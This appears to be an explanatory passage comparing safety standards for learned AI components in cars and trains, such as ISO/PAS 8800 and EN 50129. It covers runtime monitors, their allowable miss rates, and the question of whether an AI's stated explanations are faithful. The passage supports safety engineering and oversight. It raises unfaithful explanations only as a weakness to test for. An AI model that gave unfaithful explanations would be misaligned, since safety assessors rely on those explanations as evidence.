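For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It complements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed processor, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera network that misses a white trailer. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a structured argument from the manufacturer, with evidence, that the risk from the AI component is acceptable, and for this work to continue once the vehicle is in use. It does not prescribe a miss rate for monitors or a test of whether a stated reason is faithful, so the manufacturer must justify its own choices for both.

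SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) is narrower. It is an information report with no mandatory requirements, and it covers testing only during development. It therefore excludes silent running after release, when engineers could measure false alarms in real traffic.

Rail practice has stricter numerical requirements. EN 50129, the standard that also sets out the fail-safe principles for signalling, requires a safety case, which is a documented argument covering quality management, safety management and technical safety. An independent assessor examines the safety case. At the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, dangerous failures of a function must occur less than once per 100 million hours.

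The monitored controller in the example has one undetected failure in a million hours, which is more than 100 times the rate allowed at that level. To reach that level with the same controller, the monitor could miss no more than 0.01 per cent of the controller's failures. Showing this by testing would require the monitor to detect almost 30,000 independent failures without missing one. A rail engineer would more likely assign the highest level to a simple protective function, such as automatic braking at a red signal, and give the learned component a task with a less demanding target.

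A driverless train makes this division difficult because someone or something else has to notice a person or a fallen tree on the track. Conventional signalling detects other trains but not such obstacles. The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens Mobility led from 2022 to 2024, examined how to argue that learned perception is safe enough for this task on regional trains.

*Landscape of AI Safety Concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one approach using a driverless regional train. Engineers list the known weaknesses of learned components, such as poor performance on data unlike the training set, and then provide evidence that each weakness is absent or under control. A runtime monitor can supply part of this evidence. The approach makes gaps visible, but even a complete list of known weaknesses does not give the failure rate that EN 50129 requires.

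EN 50129 has no requirements for explanations because it was written for conventional signalling electronics. A list of weaknesses to control, like Schnitzer and colleagues', could include "explanations may be unfaithful". The engineers and the assessor would still have to agree on a test for this weakness, but only if the safety case used the explanations as evidence.
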